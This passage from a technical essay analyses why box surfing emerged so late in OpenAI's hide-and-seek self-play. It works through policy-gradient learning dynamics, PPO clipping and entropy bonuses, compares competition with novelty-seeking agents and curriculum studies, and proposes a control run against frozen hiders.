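The training buffer holds 320,000 chunks of 10 timesteps each, or about 13,300 games' worth of play if each chunk belongs to one agent. A behaviour that an agent shows once in a million games then appears in about one buffer in 75, and the game in which it appears supplies 24 of that buffer's chunks.

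The algorithm uses those 24 chunks heavily before discarding them. According to *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, each optimisation step consists of 60 smaller adjustments, each made on 64,000 chunks. On average, each chunk is used in 12 of these adjustments per step, or up to 48 over the four steps in which it can be reused. The next success usually comes long after those four steps.

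Much depends on whether the reward guides the agent before it succeeds. In *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima*, Vastola, Huang and colleagues (2026) used REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method, to train an agent to choose a number close to a target. In the dense version of the task, the reward improves steadily as the agent gets closer, but in the sparse version it is almost flat except near the target.

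Learning time grows only with the logarithm of the starting distance in the dense task, but it can grow exponentially in the sparse task. By the formulas for learning time, if the agent must get within a tenth of a target width, moving the start from four widths away to six lengthens learning by about 11% with dense reward. With sparse reward, the same move makes learning take almost 9,000 times as long.

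Box surfing is much closer to the sparse version, since a seeker gains nothing from being halfway through the chain. It may even lose by trying. When Vastola and colleagues added a cost for effort, some agents gave up on the target and settled for doing almost nothing. A seeker pays a similar cost whenever it drags a box to a ramp instead of chasing a hider it could have caught in the open. Let an attempt cost $c$ points on average, let a completed surf earn $G$, and let a share $s$ of attempts succeed. Attempts are worthwhile only if

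$$sG > c.$$

If each attempt at surfing subtracts 2 points and a success adds 100, at least one attempt in 50 has to succeed for the attempts to break even. Below that rate, training makes attempts less frequent, which makes surfing harder to discover.

*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports a related barrier in multi-step reasoning tasks that reward only a correct final answer. A small transformer could learn short chains by policy gradient, but beyond a critical length, the gradient at the start of training became exponentially small. Mixing easy and hard problems removed the barrier if the difficulty rose smoothly, because progress on each level made the next one learnable. Large gaps between levels brought back long plateaus followed by sudden jumps.

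Random arenas may have provided such a range of difficulty in hide-and-seek, since a box sometimes starts right beside a ramp. Variety may also encourage exploration. In the model of Vastola and colleagues, an agent whose target moves from episode to episode first learns to scatter its choices more widely, which gives it more accidental hits. It then learns much faster than an agent with a fixed target.

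### Amplification: the two-action case

Suppose an agent has already discovered a better action, and it chooses that action with probability $p$ and its usual one otherwise. Let $D$ be how much more reward the better action earns on average. The calculations in the rest of this section illustrate how the algorithms behave in simple cases and are not measurements of the 2019 runs.

The policy gives each action a score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. With two actions, only the difference $z$ between the scores matters:

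$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the exact gradient for each score. It is the action's probability multiplied by the amount by which its reward exceeds the policy's average reward. The better action exceeds the average by $(1-p)D$, so its score rises at the rate $p(1-p)D$. The other score falls at the same rate, which gives

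$$\frac{dz}{dt} = 2D\,p(1-p).$$

Time $t$ here is the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate. A small change in $z$ changes $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much, so

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2D\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

For a rare action, the important part is $p^2$. One factor of $p$ arises because the agent seldom takes the action and so seldom gets evidence that it works. The other comes from the softmax, because raising a very low score by a fixed amount adds very little probability.

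Going from probability $p_0$ to $p_1$ takes

$$t = \frac{1}{2D}\left[\frac{1}{1-p} - \frac{1}{p} + 2\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right]_{p_0}^{p_1}.$$

The action's probability takes about 905 units of time to rise from 0.001 to 0.01, about 95 to rise from 0.01 to 0.1, and about 27 to rise from 0.1 to 0.9, where one unit is $1/(2D)$. The last rise takes less than 3% of the total time. The probability is below 1% for 88% of the time, and an observer watching a few dozen games during that period would probably miss the action.

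While the action is rare, each success raises its probability by roughly the same percentage. A tenfold rise therefore takes about the same number of successes whether the probability starts at 0.001 or 0.01, but the successes arrive ten times as often in the second case. This is why the curve seems to take off, even though nothing special happens at that point.

The result carries over to chains. Suppose a behaviour needs $k$ separate decisions, each with probability $q$, and earns its reward only at the end. Its overall probability $s = q^k$ then grows according to

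$$\frac{ds}{dt} = 2kD\,s^2(1-q)^2.$$

If a five-step chain succeeds once in a million games, its success rate grows about 4.4 times as fast as that of an equally rare single action, because every success reinforces five decisions. But the growth is still proportional to the square of the success rate, so the chain still stays rare for a long time.

With more than two actions, a rare action can also fall further behind a less rewarding one. Mei and colleagues trained a policy on three actions with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. When the best action started at 5% probability and the second-best at 1%, the policy was close to optimal after 100 updates. When those two percentages were swapped, the policy first settled on the second-best action and needed more than 7,000 updates to move away from it. Both runs used exact gradients, so sampling noise didn't cause the delay.

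Mei and colleagues also prove that the policy eventually reaches the optimum in problems of this kind. After $t$ updates, the remaining error is at most $1/(c^2 t)$, where $c$ is the lowest probability that the best action ever has during training. If $c$ is ten times smaller, guaranteeing the same error takes 100 times as many updates. For tasks with many situations, the survey *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) describes specially constructed cases in which softmax policy gradient needs exponential time or longer to make substantial progress. A proof that learning eventually succeeds therefore gives little indication of whether it will succeed within 500 million games.

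### Why the comparison with natural selection is misleading

Baker's comparison of a new skill to a beneficial mutation suggests much faster growth. The standard model of selection in evolutionary game theory is called replicator dynamics. With two strategies, it gives

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = D\,p(1-p).$$

A rare strategy grows exponentially under this rule, because each individual that carries it reproduces at its own rate, however few carriers there are. Policy gradient has an extra factor of $p$. The table compares the two, with times in units of $1/(2D)$:

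| Rise in probability | Softmax policy gradient | Replicator dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 to 0.001 | 999,000 | 13.8 |
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 905 | 4.6 |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 95 | 4.8 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 27 | 8.8 |

Starting from one in a thousand, replicator dynamics spends only about a quarter of its total time below 1%. Lowering the starting value to one in a million only about doubles the total time, whereas with policy gradient it makes the total almost a thousand times longer.

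Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, showed why this matters when opponents change their behaviour. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one of them wins if the coins match. The researchers trained that player against an opponent that showed heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. By the switch, the policy-gradient learner's probability of showing tails was so low that it rose only slowly afterwards, even with the best step size they found.

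Adding a third action that always lost made the learner do much worse. Its shortfall against the best fixed choice now grew in proportion to the number of rounds, while the shortfall of Hedge, an algorithm that follows replicator dynamics in discrete steps, stayed constant.

Hennes and colleagues then changed the policy-gradient rule to remove the extra factor of $p$, which takes one line of code. In three small card and bidding games, they reversed all the rewards every 330,000 updates and trained each method 40 times with different starting networks. The changed rule adapted faster in all three games. OpenAI did not use it, but the seekers in hide-and-seek faced a similar switch when the hiders locked the ramps and an action that had been a waste of time began to earn reward.

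### What PPO changes

The $p^2$ law describes plain policy gradient with exact averages. OpenAI's version of PPO differs in several ways, some of which shorten the wait considerably.

Before each optimisation step, OpenAI rescaled the advantages in the buffer to have an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. In the two-action case, if the choice between the actions is the only source of variation, the standard deviation is $D\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Dividing by it makes a rare success stand out more, and the growth law becomes

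$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2\left[p(1-p)\right]^{3/2}.$$

The share of time spent below 1% then falls from 88% to 63%. But hide-and-seek games also vary for many other reasons, including the layout of the arena and how well each side plays. A surf that occurs once in a million games hardly affects the standard deviation, so the rescaling can't amplify it in this way, and the $p^2$ law still applies.

The same problem limits Adam, the method OpenAI used to turn gradients into weight changes. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its usual size. If surfing were the only thing left to learn, a tiny gradient would produce a normal-sized change, and the probability of surfing would grow exponentially, as in replicator dynamics. But the same weights also receive gradients from everything else the agents do. Those gradients determine the usual size, so surfing's contribution stays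 small by comparison.

The entropy bonus works differently. It adds to the reward gap a term that grows as the action becomes rarer:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2p^2(1-p)^2\left[D + c\ln\frac{1-p}{p}\right].$$

With OpenAI's coefficient $c$ of 0.01, the extra term is about 0.14 for an action with a probability of one in a million. That makes growth 14% faster if $D$ is 1, but almost 15 times as fast if $D$ is 0.01. In both cases, the growth rate is still multiplied by $p^2$.

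The bonus may matter more for keeping unpromising actions possible. If an action is worse than the usual one by $d$, its odds settle at $e^{-d/c}$ instead of falling to zero. These odds are about one in 22,000 for a loss of 0.1 and one in 485 million for a loss of 0.2. The bonus therefore preserves actions that look slightly bad but not those that look clearly bad, regardless of how much the agent knows about them. Mei and colleagues prove that an entropy bonus speeds up the final approach to the best policy, but they too do not consider it a satisfactory solution to exploration.

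PPO also reuses old data, which can help. *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares REINFORCE with a version that takes many learning steps on data from one fixed policy before collecting more. From a weak starting policy with three actions, where the best has probability $x$, ordinary REINFORCE can stay trapped for a number of steps proportional to $1/x^2$. With the right amount of reuse, the number is proportional to $(1/x)\ln(1/x)$. If $x$ is 0.001, this reduces a million steps to about 7,000, ignoring constant factors.

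OpenAI's setup is in between, since a chunk could stay in the buffer for up to 240 adjustments. But the proof assumes unlimited samples, so every batch contains the best action in its proper proportion. If a buffer contains no surfing, reusing its chunks can't help.

### Clipping and the speed limit on growth

PPO's clipping seems to be the most obvious obstacle to a rare action becoming common. With the usual clipping range of 0.2, an action with a probability of 60% can gain 12 percentage points in one update, but an action with a probability of 0.1% can gain only 0.02 points.

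Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Trust Region-Guided Proximal Policy Optimization*, show that this imbalance can nearly eliminate a good action. In their example, the best of three actions earns 1 and starts with a probability of 20%, the second-best earns 0.5 and starts at 60%, and the worst earns −50. After six updates of a simplified PPO, the expected probability of the best action is about 0.1%. When they ran this problem and a similar one with continuous actions many times, about 30% of the runs got stuck on an inferior action. They propose a wider clipping range for rarer actions.

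For an action that succeeds in every batch, however, clipping causes only a short delay, because the permitted growth compounds. If each step could raise a probability by at most a factor of 1.2, going from 0.001 to 0.5 would take

$$\frac{\ln 500}{\ln 1.2} \approx 34.1$$

steps, or 35 whole ones. Starting from one in a million, it would take 72. Even if every step required a completely new buffer, 72 steps would use less than a million games' worth of play, about 0.4% of the plateau before box surfing. Clipping alone can't explain that plateau.

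The factor of 1.2 isn't a hard limit either. Apart from the effect of shared weights, a single large adjustment can overshoot it, and Adam's momentum from earlier adjustments can push the probability further. The clipped objective doesn't then bring the probability back.

The limit also applies to single decisions, not to whole behaviours. If each decision in a chain of five becomes 1.2 times as likely, the whole chain becomes about 2.5 times as likely. At that rate, the chain's probability could rise from one in a million to one in two in 15 steps.

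The real difficulty is that most buffers contain no success to learn from. Suppose each surfed game multiplies the chance of surfing by $g$, while learning about everything else reduces it by a small share $\ell$ per buffer. With $N$ games in a buffer, a rare behaviour becomes more common on average only if

$$p\,N\ln g > \ell.$$

If a success raises the chance by 20% and the other updates lower it by 1% per buffer, the threshold is about one game in 240,000. A behaviour rarer than this tends to fade after each success, and seekers have to discover it again. A more frequent behaviour tends to become more common at an accelerating rate. The 20% and 1% don't come from hide-and-seek, but the calculation shows how seekers could have surfed many times without learning to do it regularly.

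### Learning one skill at a time

Unrelated updates might wear down a rare skill because all of an agent's skills share one network. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, studied this with an agent that faces two situations, each with a different correct action. A shared weight makes one action more likely in both situations, so progress in one can cause losses in the other. Let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be the probabilities of acting correctly in each, and write $v_1$ for $J_1(1-J_1)$ and $v_2$ for $J_2(1-J_2)$. Then

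$$\frac{dJ_1}{dt} = 2v_1^2 - v_1 v_2.$$

The first term has the same form as in the two-action case, and the second is the interference. If the agent acts correctly 1% of the time in the first situation and 10% in the second, the second term is more than four times as large as the first, and $J_1$ falls. The agent has to master the second situation before it can make progress on the first, and by then $J_1$ is even lower.

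About 20% of simulation runs that began with poor performance passed through a plateau where performance improved by no more than 0.00001 per unit of time. With eight situations, agents tended to learn the last ones separately, and each plateau lasted exponentially longer than the one before.

Schaul and colleagues found that the plateaus occur only when skills interfere with one another and the agent learns from its own current behaviour. The very flat plateaus disappeared when each situation had its own network. They also disappeared when the agent learned from uniformly random actions, because it then kept seeing successes that its own behaviour would not have produced. Supervised learning, in which the agent is told the correct action, had no plateaus in this model even with a shared network.

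Hide-and-seek meets the second condition because PPO learns from recent play. The first is less certain. Sharing a network between agents seems to have helped more than it hurt, since agents with separate policies needed more games. But one seeker's skills could still interfere with each other. For example, learning to search open ground could make it less likely to spend time on boxes.

Schaul and colleagues suggest checking for this by training a separate network for each skill on the same data. OpenAI did not report such a test, but it used an attention mechanism, which Schaul and colleagues list among the designs that may reduce interference. They caution that many deep reinforcement learning systems, including some for complex tasks, show no visible plateaus.

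### Comparing the theory with the record

The theory helps explain why the stages took such different amounts of training. Ramp defence reused skills that hiders already had, so it probably started from a much higher probability than surfing did. A lower starting probability slows both discovery and amplification.

The record gives less support to the idea that each plateau should be longer than the last. The idea holds for the seekers, but the hiders learned to defend against ramps faster than they had learned to build forts. How closely a new skill resembles an old one seems to matter more than its place in the sequence.

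The theory is most useful for showing what a log of surfing frequency could reveal. Suppose surfing began the 270-million-episode plateau at one game in a million and ended it at one in two, with a constant reward gap. The two growth laws then predict very different histories:

| Share of plateau elapsed | Softmax policy gradient | Replicator dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 game in 500,000 | 1 game in 1,000 |
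| 90% | 1 game in 100,000 | 1 game in 5 |
| 99% | 1 game in 10,000 | Almost 1 game in 2 |

Under the policy-gradient law, surfing would have become only twice as common over the first 135 million episodes, then risen from one game in 10,000 to half of all games over the last 2.7 million. Seekers would have surfed in roughly 2,500 games before surfing reached 1% of games, and the researchers would almost certainly have seen none of them. If the plateau was purely a wait for discovery, logs would contain no surfing until near the end.

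All three histories fit the published date, but a count of the games that included surfing would distinguish them. Under the policy-gradient law, $1/p$ should fall in a straight line.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes a language model trained first with partial credit, then with reward only for complete solutions. In the second phase, its success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 training steps, then suddenly rose. This matches the general shape the theory predicts, but one curve can't confirm a particular growth law.

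Amplification can also stop before the successful behaviour takes over completely. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) analyses GRPO, a relative of PPO used for language models, and finds that the probability of success settles at a fixed level that is higher than the original model's but may be below 100%. PPO's entropy bonus has a similar effect in the two-action case. With a coefficient of 0.01 and a reward gap of 0.02, the better action's probability levels off at about 88%.

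The weakest assumption, for hide-and-seek, is that the reward gap $D$ stays constant. Opponents change it as they learn. For a rare behaviour with a changing gap, the policy-gradient law becomes

$$\frac{1}{p(0)} - \frac{1}{p(t)} \approx 2\int_0^t D(u)\,du,$$

so the total gap accumulated over time determines how far the behaviour has spread. If surfing brought no advantage for half of the plateau, for instance because many hiders still left a ramp within reach, the wait would be twice as long as with a constant gap. If surfing was worse than the alternatives for a while, it would have become rarer.

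The gap can also close again before the behaviour has finished spreading. In the two-action model, the rise from 10% to 90% is the fastest part, but it still requires a gap. If hiders had started locking their spare boxes when seekers were surfing in one game in ten, surfing might never have become the seekers' usual strategy.

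## What competition adds: the comparison with novelty-seeking agents

In self-play, the reward for an action depends on what the opponents do, so a change in their strategy can make a previously useless behaviour valuable. This is the main argument for using competition to drive exploration. OpenAI also compared hide-and-seek agents with agents rewarded for novelty, and concluded that competition would scale better to complex environments. The comparison supports that conclusion much less strongly than the argument does.

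### How opponents change what is worth finding

Leibo and colleagues call any change in a policy's value relative to other policies a "challenge". It can be a loss, as when prey evolve a defence against a way of hunting, or an opportunity, as when animals reach an island without competitors. They argue that learning is good at refining behaviour that already occurs, but that the more complex a behaviour is, the less likely it is to occur by chance. An agent with a fairly good strategy can therefore get stuck at a local optimum, where every small change makes things worse even though a much better strategy exists. An opponent that learns to beat this strategy can get the agent unstuck.

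The rules of hide-and-seek show how large such a change can be. If a seeker sees nobody for the first $\tau$ of the 144 scored timesteps and then keeps a hider in view until the end, its total is

$$-\tau + (144 - \tau) = 144 - 2\tau.$$

A seeker shut out of a closed fort for the whole game scores −144. If it surfs in after 60 timesteps and keeps the hiders in view, it scores −60 + 84 = +24, a gain of 168 points.

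The same skill is worth almost nothing against hiders standing in the open. A seeker that just looks around might find them after 5 timesteps and score +134. Fetching a box first gains nothing if the seeker sees the hiders on the way, and it lowers the score by 110 points if the detour delays the first sighting to timestep 60.

A closed fort also makes experiments cheap. A seeker outside it loses a point per timestep whatever it does, so a failed attempt to surf costs nothing. In the open, the same attempt uses up time in which the seeker could have been watching a hider. Suppose hiders are in closed forts in a share $\phi$ of games, a share $s$ of surfing attempts succeed, and an attempt costs $k$ points when the hiders are in the open. The average gain from attempting to surf is then

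$$D = 168\,\phi s - (1-\phi)\,k.$$

With one success in ten attempts and a loss of 20 points, surfing raises a seeker's average score only if hiders are in closed forts in more than 54% of games. If half the attempts succeed, the threshold falls to 19%. A seeker that can tell a closed fort from an open arena can avoid most of the loss by surfing only when it is shut out.

The entropy bonus, which rewards unpredictable behaviour, may also help. When nothing a seeker does in a situation changes its reward, the bonus is the only steady influence on how it acts there, and it makes those actions more random. Good hiders could therefore push seekers to try more things, although OpenAI did not measure this effect.

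None of this causes the first surf. A larger reward gap speeds up the growth of a behaviour that seekers already show, but under the softmax dynamics it can't amplify one that never occurs. Competition helps discovery mainly by leaving seekers with useful skills and objects. When hiders began locking ramps at the edge of the arena, seekers already knew how to climb them, and the spare boxes were still unlocked.

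Skills left over from earlier practice could make agents much more likely to discover surfing by accident. If surfing takes five steps, each with a 1 in 10 chance, and earlier practice raises two of those chances to 1 in 2, accidental surfing becomes 25 times as common. An agent without opponents would have had little reason to practise climbing.

Competition can also take such advantages away, as it did when hiders in the quadrant environment pulled the only ramp into their room. Even in the main arena, ramp climbing earned much less reward once hiders routinely locked the ramps far from their forts, so updates for other skills may have weakened it during the long plateau. Leibo and colleagues ask whether autocurricula produce enough variety to replace hand-built tasks, and answer "Perhaps not". They think humans avoid repeatedly relearning the same things because human cultures retain knowledge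 for an unusually long time. An agent trained by PPO, by contrast, keeps only what its current weights encode.

### Novelty bonuses in the same arena

To compare competition with intrinsic motivation, Baker and colleagues placed agents in the hide-and-seek world and rewarded them only for reaching unfamiliar states, not for hiding or seeking.

Most of these runs used count-based exploration, with a bonus that depends on the number of visits $N(s)$ to a state $s$:

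$$r(s) = \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(s)}},$$

where $\beta$ is a constant. The hundredth visit to a state earns a tenth of the bonus for the first, and the ten-thousandth a hundredth. Because positions and speeds are continuous, the program has to sort them into bins before it can count anything.

Baker and colleagues also confined the starting positions to a quarter of the play area, so that agents had to move to reach unfamiliar states. With hide-and-seek's random starting positions, a novelty-seeking agent would have encountered most box positions without moving anything.

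They tried three descriptions of the state:

- the two-dimensional positions of the boxes, with a single agent
- the positions, rotations and velocities of the boxes, again with a single agent
- everything the agents observe, with one to three agents

Agents and boxes moved most when the state contained only box positions. With that state, the agents learned to navigate and regularly interacted with the boxes. As more information was added to the state, both moved much less, especially the boxes.

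The number of possible states helps explain the fall. If the program sorts each coordinate into 30 bins, a single box has 900 possible positions, and an agent soon has to push it somewhere new to keep earning the full bonus. If rotation and velocity add four more numbers, there are

$$30^6 = 729 \text{ million}$$

possible states for the same box. The agent can then find new ones by nudging the box at slightly different speeds.

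Baker and colleagues also tested random network distillation, a method meant for such large state descriptions. It uses a fixed network $f$ with random weights and trains a second network $\hat{f}$ to reproduce its output on the states that agents visit. The bonus is proportional to the remaining error,

$$\left\|\hat{f}(s) - f(s)\right\|^2.$$

The error is small for familiar states and tends to be small for similar ones, so the method needs no table of counts. It did slightly better than counting with one to three agents and the full observations.

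Baker and colleagues concluded that count-based methods need a person to pick out the interesting parts of the state, whereas self-play doesn't. OpenAI added that the novelty-seeking agents moved objects "in a seemingly undirected fashion", while the hide-and-seek agents did things people can recognise, such as building shelters. The company expected competition to be the more scalable way to produce skills relevant to humans.

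### What the comparison leaves out

Movement is a weak measure of skill. A hider that starts beside a doorway may block the doorway by pushing a box half a metre and locking it, while an agent that drags a box in circles all game moves it much further and achieves nothing. Baker and colleagues offered movement only as a proxy for meaningful interaction. The agent that counted box positions did well by that measure, but OpenAI watched it and judged its behaviour aimless. The case for competition therefore depends heavily on researchers' impressions of how agents behaved.

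The first two state descriptions both used a single agent, so the larger state probably did reduce movement. The widest description used one to three agents, so it is unclear how much of the further fall came from the extra agents.

A more basic problem is that the novelty-seeking agents had no opponents. A fort is useful only for hiding, so an agent with nobody to hide from would have no reason to build one even if it explored perfectly. The hide-and-seek agents had a reward for hiding or finding, opponents who made this difficult, and opponents who kept improving. The novelty-seeking agents had none of these, so the comparison can't show which of the three produced the forts, the ramp use or the surfing.

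Baker and colleagues have a good reason for giving the novelty-seeking agents no opponent if the question is how to obtain useful skills without designing a task for each one. The opponent is then part of the method being tested, and adding one to the comparison would defeat the purpose. But a test of whether novelty-seeking agents would miss an exploit that competing agents find must give the novelty-seeking agents a chance to benefit from it.

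The published measurements can't rule out that novelty-seeking agents surfed. Standing on a moving box is an unusual state, so with ramps in the arena and the agent's own position in the state description, a novelty bonus would be large for the first few occurrences. It would then shrink with each visit, reaching a thousandth of its original size by the millionth. Under competition, surfing into a fort stays worth 168 points until the hiders respond. Novelty bonuses may therefore be better suited to discovering a behavior, and competition to amplifying it. A graph of box movement doesn't show whether either happened with surfing.

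### Five transfer tests

Baker and colleagues also wanted a more objective measure than watching games. They replaced the final layer of the hide-and-seek agents' networks and trained the agents further on five new tasks with the same kinds of objects and actions. They compared these agents with others pretrained by count-based exploration and with networks without pretraining.

| Test | What the agent has to do | Result of hide-and-seek training |
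|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch six boxes disappear to the left or right behind a wall and report how many went each way | Slightly worse than count-based training |
| Lock and return | Find a box among six rooms, lock it and return to the start | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Sequential lock | Use ramps to move between rooms and lock four boxes in an order it has to discover | Slightly better than both alternatives |
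| Construction from blueprint | Put a box on each of one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final reward as no pretraining, but slower learning |

For the object-counting test, Baker and colleagues froze the agent's policy and trained only a small added network to read the answer from the agent's memory. They used ordinary reinforcement learning for the other four tests.

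The hide-and-seek agents did better on three of the five tests, which is some evidence that competition helps. Their failure to do better on shelter construction is the most surprising result, since hiders had spent hundreds of millions of games building shelters. OpenAI concedes that the agents clearly can place objects precisely in hide-and-seek but could not use that skill elsewhere after a small amount of further training.

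Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' skills are "entangled", meaning that the network doesn't store them as separate parts that another task could reuse. They suggest that hide-and-seek helped on three tests because the agents had learned useful ways of representing what they saw. To do better on the other two, the agents would have had to reuse the skills themselves. The results partly fit this view when the researchers tested policies saved at different points in training. Memory, measured by the navigation tests, improved during training, but performance on the construction tests did not follow the agents' progress through the stages.

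Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, asked in Quanta Magazine whether such work aims to fit agents to one niche, as evolution does, or to reproduce the ability of humans and higher animals to solve problems they have never met. The transfer results on shelter construction suggest that hide-and-seek did much more to fit agents to a niche. Igor Mordatch, who worked on the project, told the magazine that the agents' behaviour seemed humanlike but that it was unclear whether they organise knowledge as humans do, and Baker did not claim that they were intelligent.

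These tests provide little evidence about exploits, because none of them rewards an agent for finding an unexpected use of the physics. An agent could do badly on all five and still be very good at exploiting the arena it trained in.

### Competitors in a simpler game

A smaller experiment from DeepMind is a fairer comparison, because its curious agents also had a task to solve. In *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning*, Leibo, Perolat and colleagues (2018) invented Clamity, a game in which each agent begins as a swimming larva. It can settle at any moment, after which it grows a shell, collects food and can never move again. Rich patches of nutrients lie more than ten steps from the start.

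Settling at once is a tempting local optimum. An episode lasts 250 steps, so an agent that settles in ordinary water at step $t$ receives about

$$(250 - t) \times \text{reward per step}.$$

Settling at step 12 instead of step 1 lowers the reward by only about 4%, but each step before the agent reaches a patch makes the result slightly worse. Agents see only part of the map, so they have to keep swimming without any sign that a patch is ahead.

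When many agents share the same water, shells that touch become unhealthy and collect no food, so agents do better by spreading out. With enough agents, some reach the patches. To keep the comparison fair, Leibo and colleagues tested the trained agents alone, even if they had learned mostly in a crowd.

Agents that trained alone never escaped the local optimum, even with a curiosity bonus based on errors in predicting the next observation. The curious agents occasionally found the patches, especially early in training, but too rarely for this to show up in a smoothed graph of reward. Agents that trained among competitors, in groups that grew where agents did well, found the patches and kept returning to them.

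The curious agents had made the discovery, but training did not make it more common. The experiment suggests that competition can turn a rare success into regular behaviour where a novelty bonus does not, at least in a game that penalises agents for keeping the same strategy.

Leibo and colleagues also tested whether the group size had to change. Agents in groups fixed at 32 found the patches too, though apparently less consistently, and they eventually went back to settling immediately. Competition could therefore lead to the discovery without population growth, but it didn't guarantee that agents would keep the skill.

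The design favours competition in one respect, because neighbours make the starting area less rewarding and so push agents towards the patches. A ring of lifeless shells around the start might do the same, but the experiment did not test this. It therefore shows that crowding helps, but not whether the benefit comes from competitors that learn or just from an obstacle in the right place.

### A hider that never moves

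An experiment in OpenAI's environment comes closer to making that separation. *Variational Automatic Curriculum Learning for Sparse-Reward Cooperative Multi-Agent Problems* (2021), which Yi Wu of the original hide-and-seek team co-wrote, includes a task called Ramp-Use. One seeker has to get into a closed room where a hider stays in a fixed place. The seeker's reward is much the same as in the full game, but the hider never learns.

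Each method trained for 25 million timesteps with three seeds. PPO with randomly chosen layouts averaged 15.3% success, with large differences between seeds. The study's own method reached 99.7%. It began with easy layouts, in which the ramp already stood against the wall and the seeker beside it, and gradually moved to harder ones.

A seeker can therefore learn to use a ramp without an opponent that adapts. A closed room, a clear reward and a suitable range of difficulty were enough. Training took the equivalent of about 104,000 games of 240 timesteps, whereas OpenAI's seekers took 75 million games to get from the first forts to ramp use. Much of this difference comes from Ramp-Use being an easier task, with one ramp and one seeker that could observe the whole arena.

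Another tested method, AMIGo, trains a teacher to set the agent increasingly difficult goals. It averaged 40.8%, but its results varied so much between seeds that its advantage over random layouts is uncertain. Results differed greatly among methods that set goals automatically. One that generated training tasks with a neural network reached only 6.4%, while one that worked outwards from easy starting positions reached 76.7%.

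*Variational Automatic Curriculum Learning for Sparse-Reward Cooperative Multi-Agent Problems* also trained agents on a harder version of lock and return, one of OpenAI's transfer tests. Two agents had to lock two boxes and return to where they started. After 180 million timesteps, agents trained on random layouts succeeded less than 1% of the time, compared with about 97% for agents trained on gradually harder layouts. None of these agents had played hide-and-seek, which shows that competition isn't the only way to acquire the skill. However, they could see the whole arena, which makes the task easier than OpenAI's in that respect.

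Supporters of competition can convincingly argue that it saves designers work. In this experiment, people had to build the closed room, decide that getting into it was worth learning, and work out which layouts were easy. In hide-and-seek, the hiders built the rooms themselves and made them harder to enter as the seekers improved. But this doesn't show that seekers need an adapting opponent to learn, and for ramp use the experiment suggests that they don't.

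### The missing run against frozen hiders

Nobody appears to have published the corresponding test for box surfing. It would freeze the hiders' policy just after ramp defence emerged and continue training the seekers against it. The hiders would keep building forts and locking ramps but would never adapt to anything new. The table compares this run with existing ones.

| Training | Reward for hiding or finding | What the agents face | Do opponents keep learning? |
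|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's hide-and-seek | Yes | Hiders and seekers | Yes |
| OpenAI's novelty-seeking agents | No | No opponents | – |
| Ramp-Use | Yes | A motionless hider in a closed room | No |
| Missing run | Yes | Fort-building hiders | No |

If seekers learned to surf about as often and as soon against frozen hiders as against learning ones, a hard task with a clear reward would explain the late part of the 2019 result. If they rarely learned to surf against frozen hiders, the hiders' continued adaptation would explain more of it. Adding a novelty bonus to the seekers' normal reward in some runs would test intrinsic motivation fairly, which the 2019 experiments did not do.

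There is reason to expect that frozen hiders would be enough. The published record includes no new hider strategy during the long plateau, so the seekers probably faced much the same problem for most of it. The hiders' policy was surely still changing in detail, but the run was already fairly close to one against fixed opponents. On this view, competition created the problem within the first 110 million episodes, and the seekers then mainly needed a very large number of attempts to solve it by surfing.

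The strongest counterargument is that small changes in the hiders' policy could matter a lot. Any frozen policy has weaknesses. For example, its forts might leave a gap when the boxes start in a certain corner, and seekers could learn to use that gap instead of surfing. Hiders that keep learning would close it, and removing the easier ways in could make surfing the best remaining option. If so, seekers facing frozen hiders would score well without ever learning to surf, so the test would have to count the games in which seekers surf rather than rely on reward alone.

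Starting the seekers from random behaviour would test whether the order in which competition teaches skills matters. Leibo and colleagues point out that a beginner trained only against a Go grandmaster would never win and so would have nothing to learn from. Untrained seekers might have the same problem against hiders that had already mastered forts and ramp defence. If experienced seekers learned to surf against frozen hiders but untrained seekers did not, most of the value of competition would come from the order in which it taught the earlier skills.

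Frozen hiders would also help to test whether a rare success quickly takes over. They can't respond to surfing by locking the spare boxes, so the reward gap would stay much steadier than in the original runs. Counting the games in which seekers surf would then test more cleanly whether surfing grows as slowly at first as the policy-gradient theory predicts.

Outside researchers expressed doubts to Quanta Magazine, but not about this control. Wojciech Jaśkowski found nothing groundbreaking in the methods and doubted that the work would be useful. Mordatch replied that hide-and-seek differs from earlier games because it gave the agents room to grow and to make their own tools. That description is generous, since the designers supplied the boxes and ramps and expected the forts, but it fits box surfing better than the earlier strategies.

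Joel Leibo told the magazine that hide-and-seek was another robust example of agents creating increasingly difficult tasks for each other. Leibo co-wrote both the essay on autocurricula and the Clamity study, and OpenAI thanked him for feedback on its own work, so he is a proponent of the theory and not an independent judge of it. The published stages fit his description, since opponents created problems and agents solved them, but they can't show that agents exploring in another way would have failed to solve the same problems.

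## Self-play in other games: exploits found and exploits missed

Two years before hide-and-seek, OpenAI researchers trained simulated bodies to compete against each other using much the same tools. *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017) used PPO and the MuJoCo simulator, and Igor Mordatch worked on both projects. The agents learned to block, duck, tackle and feint, although the rewards did not specify most of these skills. Later work on the board game Go found that self-play had failed to expose a weakness in programs far stronger than any human professional.

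### Wrestlers and goalkeepers

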